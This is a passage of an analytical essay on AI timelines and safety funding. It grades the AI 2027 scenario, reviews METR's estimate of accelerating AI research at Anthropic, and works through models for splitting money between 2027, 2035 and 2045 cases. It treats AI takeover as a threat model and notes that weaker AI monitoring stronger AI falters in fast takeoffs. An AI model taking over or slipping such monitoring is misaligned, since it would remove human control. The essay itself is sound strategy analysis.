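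Expectations about AI also change much faster than those about emissions did. Rob Wiblin (2026) writes that short timelines "swept the AI world" in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first models that reason at length before answering. By the second half of the year, forecasts were even later than before those models. Then coding agents improved quickly, and in April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Many other researchers expected longer timelines, according to the update.

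Researchers used RCP8.5 for over a decade without changing its assumptions. No AI forecast has had time to become that established. A three-year grant from early 2025 is still running, although sentiment about AI timelines has changed twice since then.

### What funders pay for

Nobody appears to have measured how AI safety money and staff time are divided between scenarios where advanced AI arrives early and those where it arrives late, though people in the field have suggested it. Without that analysis, the best evidence is the kind of work funders support.

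Some of that work makes little sense if 2027 is the default. Funders have long paid for doctoral scholarships, introductory courses and mathematical theory that could take a decade to become useful. A student who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031, nearly four years after superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. A three-month fellowship, by contrast, can put somebody in a safety job within a year. Funding for the slower programmes shows that funders haven't committed everything to the fast case, but not how much they have committed to it.

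A complete list of grants wouldn't show whether funders treat the fastest forecasts as the default either. Suppose a funder spends 40% of its budget on testing current AI models, 30% on new laws and 30% on doctoral scholarships (again, invented numbers). Only the scholarships clearly depend on AI arriving late. The tests and laws would help if it arrives in 2028, but they might also help if it arrives in 2040. The share spent because of the fast forecasts could therefore be anything from zero to 70%, depending on what the funder would have supported if it had expected AI later.

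Even 70% wouldn't prove that the funder expects AI in 2028, because it might favour that case for its leverage rather than its likelihood.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that AI safety treats the fastest forecasts as its default. Fast forecasts have had a large share of the attention, and some AI companies set goals that match them. There isn't good evidence that most safety funding goes to work based on these forecasts, or that funders who favour the fast case have mistaken it for the likely one. Hobbhahn's post and the role-playing exercise are compatible with treating it as a severe case worth preparing for.

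The equivalent claim about RCP8.5 was easier to check because researchers had to name the scenario they used and critics could search for it, while a grant for testing AI models may not mention a date.

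## How have the fastest AI forecasts compared with events?

RCP8.5 diverged from events as clean energy became cheaper and the growth in coal use slowed. *AI 2027* was published only 20 months ago, but it is much easier to check than a scenario for 2100 because it makes dated predictions about benchmark scores, company revenues and computing power. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in February and August 2026.

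### Marking *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation took six months to rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, after two or three months, so events moved at somewhat under half the predicted pace.

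The overall score was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group thought this gave computing power too much weight, so it averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. That choice is sensible because computing power is only an input and the scenario is about what AI can do. It is also reassuring that the group, which was grading its own work, chose a method that lowered the score.

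| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue (the latest month times 12) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June | By October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

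The length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model that matched the scenario. The figure is only 0.66 when compared with the line on the group's original published graph, because that graph contained an error.

By August, the group put the overall pace at 70–90% in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise was probably real, since AI companies' revenue had kept climbing. But the group had also dropped its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including a SWE-bench prediction that had scored badly, and for late-2025 computing power. The two scores therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

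The scenario has been less accurate about people and governments than about technology. Its least accurate numerical forecast was for public concern about AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. In the scenario, China combines its AI projects in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario also has OpenBrain secure enough by then to keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled staff. The group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against AI agents.

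### From late 2029 to late 2027

The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. In April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was METR's data on the length of coding tasks that AI can do. Kokotajlo had estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and he revised that to every four months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, requires 11 doublings, which would take about 60 months at the slower rate and 44 at the faster one.

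Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which brings his forecast forward by about another six months at the faster rate. This was a judgment call, made because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic.

For August, the group wanted a method that didn't require guessing the right task length, so it used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolated the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

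The starting value for uplift is the weak point. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of software developers, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in a survey. Raising the starting value from 1.2 to 4, with the other two estimates unchanged, moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027.

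The forecasters then adjusted their models' results by judgment. These are the dates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by which each gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

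They were only five months apart on the earliest plausible date but four decades apart on the latest. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on task length, uplift and company revenue, gave him nearly the same answer. The group admitted it might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The next revision came after METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

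*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, reports METR's estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly a change, to 2.9.

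Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a much more capable model. If progress jumped once with Mythos and then returned to its old rate, the jump would be weak evidence about progress in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.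 That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than Mowshowitz describes.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that it might soon.

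Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

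Doubling the pace of progress would be a bigger change than it may appear. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation runs as follows:

1. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each normally provides half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).
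2. Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each. To triple output with the same computing power, researchers have to do nine times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speed-up of 4 to 9 after the second step and about 10 after the third. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. These figures agree well, but they are sensitive to METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the first two steps give a speed-up of only about 3.

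Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic's statements are a little more cautious than METR's estimate. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic told investors it might imminently meet that threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

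### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project responded within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which it admitted writing quickly. It forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. As in August, the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

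| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
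| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because they all use recent data about one company.

The February 2027 date is the weakest. The group calculated that METR's figures imply that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times, which is about 1 plus 80% of the 0.9 increase in pace. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. The model may therefore be wrong, though the group looked for the fault and couldn't reach strong conclusions. The February date comes from the same model, using only the fewer than 4% of simulations that fit the 1.7 figure. Requiring those simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well moved the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of them.

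In November, Lifland and colleagues also calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the same group had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Both can be true, because the August score measures how far AI has come since April 2025 and the November figure measures how much AI is accelerating progress now.

This doesn't explain everything, because the August score included uplift, which was then one of the measures furthest behind. In February, uplift had scored 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo attributed this mostly to a mistaken starting point. The group had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, so actual uplift stayed below the forecast even though it rose about as steeply.

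Estimated uplift went from far behind the forecast to five months ahead of it in nine months, probably because uplift grew extremely fast and is also very hard to measure. Until November, the group had to estimate uplift mainly from surveys and opinions, whereas METR had access to the company's data. At the low end of METR's range, the five-month lead would probably disappear.

### Who has forecast AI progress well?

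Most other forecasters expected less progress than there has been. In October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared several groups' forecasts, along with his own, over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Who | What they expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical events | OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
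| Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

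Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. Company heads have reasons to exaggerate, but they also see their own models before anyone else does.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Todd also correctly expected most of the economy to carry on much as before.

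This comparison is informal, and the forecasting errors have a common cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. Many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued. Anyone who doubted that the faster progress would last would have forecast too low on FrontierMath, coding and task length, so the many misses are closer to one mistake than to several independent ones.

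The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found more mixed results. Its review covers a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark (88%, against a result of 80.9%), and too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against a result of 82%).

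The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

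Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### The case for slower progress

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has long argued that full automation is decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

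Erdil can accept the benchmark results and still disagree with Lifland. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, so that researchers can run them cheaply on every new model. RE-Bench, for example, tests AI research skills with a few self-contained problems that give quick feedback. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code, many tasks going on at once, and experiments whose results are hard to interpret. AI companies can also train their models much more easily on tasks that a computer can mark, so one would expect AI to improve fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure.

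METR's estimate has the same limitation because it covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to broader work. Later in November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' AI research skills were also becoming harder to measure as they improved.

Another argument for the slower view, independent of benchmarks, is that the tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did half of a company's research work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast, and further improvement in AI's half would not make it any faster. If AI did 90% of the work, the limit would be a tenfold speed-up. A doubling of the pace could therefore be the start of a rapid acceleration, or it could be most of the speed-up AI can provide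 until it masters the remaining tasks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. This counts against the slower view, but the details are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Outside AI companies, the effects are still modest. Todd writes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Second Thoughts argues that businesses struggle to fit AI into their work, and that AI companies' revenue, though enormous for such a young technology, is small compared with what models this capable should earn. Lifland replied that isolated stories about difficulties are weak evidence compared with the growth in revenue, which had exceeded the predictions in *AI 2027*.

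Lifland has the stronger argument on revenue. The lack of an effect on GDP is also weaker evidence for the slow view than it seems, because most forecasters expected none by now, including many who think AI will soon transform the economy. But a company can earn $65 billion a year from AI that helps people do their jobs and still be far from building AI that can do those jobs alone.

### Why a good record doesn't confirm a fast takeoff

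A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, the first about AI improving steadily until early 2027 and the second about it taking over most office work within months. Nearly all the predictions that anyone has graded so far belong to the first story.

Suppose AI's ability doubles over the next 12 months (these numbers are invented). If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, they take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 40 months. AI's ability would keep doubling within that time until it hit some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the last, because good ideas get harder to find, there would be only three in the same 40 months. The two futures are identical for the first year. The second doubling would come after about 20 months in one and 25 in the other, and noise in the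 data could easily hide that difference.

Schwalm and colleagues' defence of RCP8.5 had a similar weakness, because it relied on years in which the pathways had barely begun to separate.

Second Thoughts argues that fast and slow views of AI will predict nearly the same things until AI is already very strong. Lifland disagreed and expected plenty of evidence before then, though he thought it would need careful interpretation. METR's report is the best evidence of this kind so far because it measures the feedback itself, while benchmark scores measure only what AI can do. The report makes a fast takeoff seem more likely. But it gives only one estimate of the speed-up over one year, and we would need to measure how quickly the speed-up grows to know whether it feeds on itself.

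### In the tail or near the middle?

In April 2025, *AI 2027* was faster than its authors' median forecasts and far faster than most others. But by November 2026, all its authors who took part in the latest update thought that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was more likely than not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

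Mowshowitz nevertheless worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks it is a realistic possibility, but that a plan should also work if it doesn't happen. In the full scenario, a superhuman AI researcher has to go on to produce superintelligence by December 2027. The AI Futures Project, whose members are the people most sympathetic to the scenario, gives a 35–65% chance of AI that surpasses top experts before 2028, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

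These opinions have limits as evidence. People who publish AI timelines are a small group who read one another's work, and many of them changed their minds in the same two weeks because of one partly redacted report. Most AI researchers aren't among them, and the large survey Todd cites is from 2024. The AI Futures Project's dates also leave out the chance that governments or companies slow AI down.

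An early date for automated AI research is therefore now near the middle of opinion among people who follow AI closely. The full *AI 2027* scenario, with superintelligence by the end of next year, is probably somewhat faster than the middle view, but even sceptics no longer consider it very unlikely. Erdil's 20% allows an extra year beyond the scenario's end, but it is still four times the chance that climate specialists gave in 2016 to emissions as high as RCP8.5's, assuming weak climate policy.

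## How much weight should a funder give the fast case?

In 2015, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared the chance that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years with the chance that it would arrive in the 50 years after that. Their median answer made early arrival about a fifth as likely. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, still argued that the field might be spending too little on the early case, because people would have less time to solve the problem and fewer of them would be working on it. ("Early" meant before 2035, which now counts as a fairly long timeline.)

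The likeliest future is the best one to plan for only if money does about as much good in every future. A funder today might expect companies to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, which is no longer an unusual view, and still spend most of its money preparing for later dates, because a grant made now can't do much in 13 months.

### A rule for comparing timelines

For each timeline, a funder has to estimate how likely it is, how much the money would reduce the risk of disaster in it, and how good the future would be if people avoided the disaster. Multiplying these gives the timeline's priority:

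priority = probability × risk reduction × value of the future saved

The disaster is usually an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control from people. The rule includes the value of the future because preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then uses the same AI to rule the world. Leverage means all the factors in the rule except the probability.

Cotton-Barratt's version leaves out the value of the future but includes a way to estimate the risk reduction. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort might add about the same chance of solving it. The benefit of one more person-year of work is then inversely proportional to the total. If people will put in 1,000 person-years before an early deadline and 10,000 before a late one, an extra person-year helps ten times as much in the early case.

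The institute's researchers typically guessed that the late case would receive ten times as much work as the early case, and that people in 2015 could target work at the early case about 1.5 times as well. By these guesses, extra work on the early case would be about three times as valuable as extra work on the late case, even though the early case is much less likely (0.22 × 10 × 1.5 = 3.3).

This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that the field grows in proportion to the work already done, so making it 1% bigger today also makes it 1% bigger decades from now. Under that assumption, the late case is about 1.5 times as valuable as the early one.

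The inputs were guesses by five to eight colleagues. In the first calculation, the lowest guesses for all three inputs give a ratio of 0.12 and the highest give 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case was clearly far more valuable than the other, but leaned weakly towards putting more effort into the early case.

### Arguments for favouring short timelines

The argument from neglect still applies. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will get the chance to work on safety, so each of them matters more. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that near-term work is easier to target. Someone preparing for 2027 can make a good guess at which companies, technical methods and politicians will matter, but nobody can do that for 2040.

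Takeover is also probably more likely if AI arrives early. Forethought points out that the most promising safety methods use weaker, trusted AI to train and monitor stronger AI. These methods work less well if each new system is far more capable than the one monitoring it, which is more likely in a fast takeoff. A higher risk also leaves more room for safety work to reduce it. Good work could in principle cut a 40% chance of takeover by up to 40 percentage points, but a 5% chance by at most 5.

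One problem with this argument is that today's AI may be unusually easy to align, because it learns a detailed understanding of human values from human writing. Forethought notes that very advanced AI is most likely to be of this kind if it arrives soon, which would make short timelines somewhat safer.

A high risk can also be hard to reduce. Suppose some piece of work multiplies the odds of avoiding a takeover by 1.5. A 50% chance of avoiding one rises to 60%, but a 2% chance rises only to about 3%, and a 95% chance to just under 97%. The same work therefore does the most good when the chance is near 50%. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless should work on slower ones. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for playing as if you'll draw one of the few cards that can still save you.

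People can also switch from fast plans to slow ones more easily than from slow to fast. If 2027 passes without a crisis, a researcher who spent the year testing AI models can start a slower project in 2028, but if a crisis does come that year, one who assumed that AI would arrive in 2035 can't go back and prepare for it.

But switching late can leave too little time for some long-term work. Delaney acknowledges that building a community takes years and can't be rushed at the end, and Forethought says some long-term work is worth starting now for the same reason. The argument for switching late works best for projects that take about the same time whenever they start and don't build on their own earlier progress.

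### Arguments for favouring longer ones

A funder that expects more time can build up its resources first. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that growth continued, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. It could also shrink, lose its money or drift from its original aims.

More money doesn't reduce risk in proportion, though. On a long timeline, governments and other donors will have had more time to notice the problem, so the best opportunities may already have funding. Forethought lists this as a reason each extra dollar could do less.

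Understanding improves with time too. Toby Ord gives a Cold War example in his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). The US and the Soviet Union both wanted to have fewer nuclear bombers, but each needed proof that the other had made cuts. Eventually someone suggested sawing the bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time, and that many people who say an AI treaty can't be verified have thought about it for less than a day.

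Some work also has to happen in sequence, so ten times the money won't make it ten times as fast. Ord calls this serial depth in an earlier article on the timing of such work. For example, before two countries can sign a treaty on AI chips, somebody has to decide which chips matter, and then engineers have to find a way to count them.

Delaney adds two reasons that depend on who is doing the work. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in 2035 than in 2027. And anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to regulate AI for safety can expect advocacy to work better if advanced AI arrives after that administration leaves office.

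A slow project can be worth funding even if it has a good chance of finishing too late. Ord's example is a five-year project that loses 20% or even 50% of its expected value because AI might arrive first. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the best quick project, it still does at least five times as much on average. Ord adds that people fear feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work useless, but he says this feeling wouldn't show they had chosen badly.

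Delaney finds the arguments for short timelines slightly stronger and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of the timeline. In the invented odds for the town's flood wall, the 30th percentile was the end of year 2 and the median was year 5. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic, since in theory a planner should add up the benefits of an action over every possible date.

*AI risk timelines* (Colbourn 2026) argues for an even earlier date. Colbourn wants a global treaty banning superintelligence, and thinks the deadline for it should be the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI. In January, Colbourn put that date within 2026. Such an early deadline makes sense if the harm would be severe and people can prepare in time. But if the treaty takes five years to negotiate, a one-year deadline doesn't help, and might push campaigners towards whatever they can finish in a year.

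### Forethought's three cases

A January 2026 Forethought note by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor is the most detailed attempt to compare the leverage of different timelines. It covers three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds the most advanced AI | One of today's leading US companies | Probably someone in the US, perhaps a new company or the government, but possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
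| Takeoff | Fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower than in either earlier case |
| Society | Much like today's | Has lived with AI for a decade | Has built AI deeply into the economy |
| AI safety community | Fairly rich, but unable to spend most of its money usefully in time | More time to grow and hire | 20 more years of learning and saving, but perhaps fewer good ways to spend |

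MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good the future would be in these cases if people avoided an AI takeover. They assumed that most of the value comes from getting close to the best possible future, and that this requires four further things to go right. Each percentage below is conditional on there being no takeover and on everything in the rows above it having gone right.

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
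| --- | --- | --- |
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great war | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They think their values through and bargain well with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
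| **Value of the future (the product)** | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

(Taylor's percentages for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. The note gives 0.14.)

Taylor estimates that the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case, and MacAskill estimates 1.54 times as much. Both also value the 2035 case more than the 2045 case, Taylor by a factor of 1.93 and MacAskill by 1.58.

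Taylor's reasoning for the top row shows why the risk is lowest at the middle date. In the 2027 case, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of a lead big enough to dominate every other country, and a 22% chance that a few people would then seize power there. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, and a 50% chance that a few people would then seize power. The combined risk is 24%. In the 2035 case, the world has had more time to prepare, and the chance of a seizure of power following a US lead falls to 10%. China's chance of dominating rises to 30%, but the total risk is still lower, at about 20%. In the 2045 case, China's chance reaches 50% and the total risk rises again.

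MacAskill thinks a near-best future is far less likely than Taylor does, mostly because he is more pessimistic about who will hold power. This doesn't affect the rule, which compares timelines and depends only on the ratio between them. Their two ratios are fairly close, but the estimates aren't independent, because MacAskill and Taylor worked together, used the same four steps and made similar assumptions about China.

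They have serious doubts about the numbers. They call some of them "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable. Before doing the calculation, both had expected longer timelines to have better futures, because a fast takeoff seemed chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully considered that China is more likely to lead if timelines are longer. Their main point is that planners should take the value of the future into account at all.

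### Different advice for researchers and funders

If 2035 is worth 1.29 times as much as 2027, someone trying to prevent a takeover has more leverage in the 2027 case only if they can reduce the risk there by more than 1.29 times as much. With MacAskill's figure, the threshold is 1.54, so a researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than 1.54 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there.

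Forethought advises researchers and policymakers who already know the field well to focus on short timelines, and funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, skilled people will be in short supply, and it is hard to see how new projects could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then. More time lets funders train people and start organisations. A slower takeoff could also include a long period when AI can do the work of human researchers and remains under control. A funder could then pay for as many AI researchers as it wanted, without having to find and train each one.

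Delaney also thinks the answer depends on the person, so employees of leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast.

Some work aims to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups or helping societies reason better. Its benefits last only if there is no takeover. If the chance of avoiding one is 60% in a fast world and 85% in a slow one (invented numbers), the same improvement is worth about 1.4 times as much in the slow world. Forethought tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on dates around 2045.

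The note deliberately leaves out how likely each timeline is. Its advice covers where money would do the most good if each date were certain, so funders still have to weight each timeline by how likely they think it is.

### Putting the probabilities back

The table below uses Taylor's values for the future, scaled so that 2027 is 1. The risk reductions are invented, on the assumption that a grant does equally well in the first two cases and half as well in 2045, when governments might already have dealt with much of the problem. The last two columns show the priorities for two funders. The first funder assigns the three cases probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second assigns them 20%, 50% and 30%.

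| Case | Value of the future | Risk reduction | Priority for the first funder | Priority for the second funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | **0.50** | 0.20 |
| 2035 | 1.29 | 1 | 0.39 | **0.65** |
| 2045 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The two funders differ only in their forecasts, but the first should give priority to the 2027 case and the second to the 2035 case. If the 2045 case stays at 20%, the priority switches between the other two when the probability of the 2027 case is about 45%. This year, many people who follow AI closely changed their forecasts by more than enough to cross that threshold.

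The value of the future matters less here than one might expect. If both funders set it to 1 in every case, perhaps because they care mainly about people alive today, each funder's top case stays the same. MacAskill's ratio would raise the first funder's priority for 2035 to 0.46, still below 0.50.

The risk reduction could easily matter more. If a grant reduces risk only a third as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case, the first funder's priority for 2027 drops to 0.17, well below the priority for 2035. For this funder, 2027 stays ahead only if a grant reduces risk at least 77% as much in that case as in the 2035 case.

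Forethought puts no number on this. When it published the note, almost two years remained until the end of 2027, and now about 13 months remain. The fast case has become more likely, which raises its priority, but the time left to spend money on it has roughly halved, which lowers it. A funder that updates only its forecast will overestimate how much the priority of the fast case has risen.

### Why the top case shouldn't get everything

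If both cases have received the same amount so far, a priority of 0.50 against 0.39 is a reason to put the next dollar into the 2027 case, but not every dollar. Funders make the best grants first, so each further dollar does less good, and after a while the next dollar does more in the 2035 case.

If each doubling of spending on a case adds the same benefit, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of the next dollar is the case's priority divided by what people have already spent on it. The best split is then proportional to the priorities. The first funder would put 52% of the total into the 2027 case, 41% into 2035 and 7% into 2045. The second would choose 21%, 68% and 11%.

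These shares should describe the whole field's spending, so a small funder has to consider what others are funding. Suppose other funders have already committed $700 million to the 2027 case, $250 million to 2035 and $50 million to 2045 (invented figures). By the first funder's priorities, the next dollar does about twice as much good in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case (0.39/250 against 0.50/700). Even 2045, with a priority of only 0.07, is a better choice than 2027. So a funder could be right to spend nothing more on the fast case, even if they believe it is the most likely and the most important.

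### When would the typical catastrophe happen?

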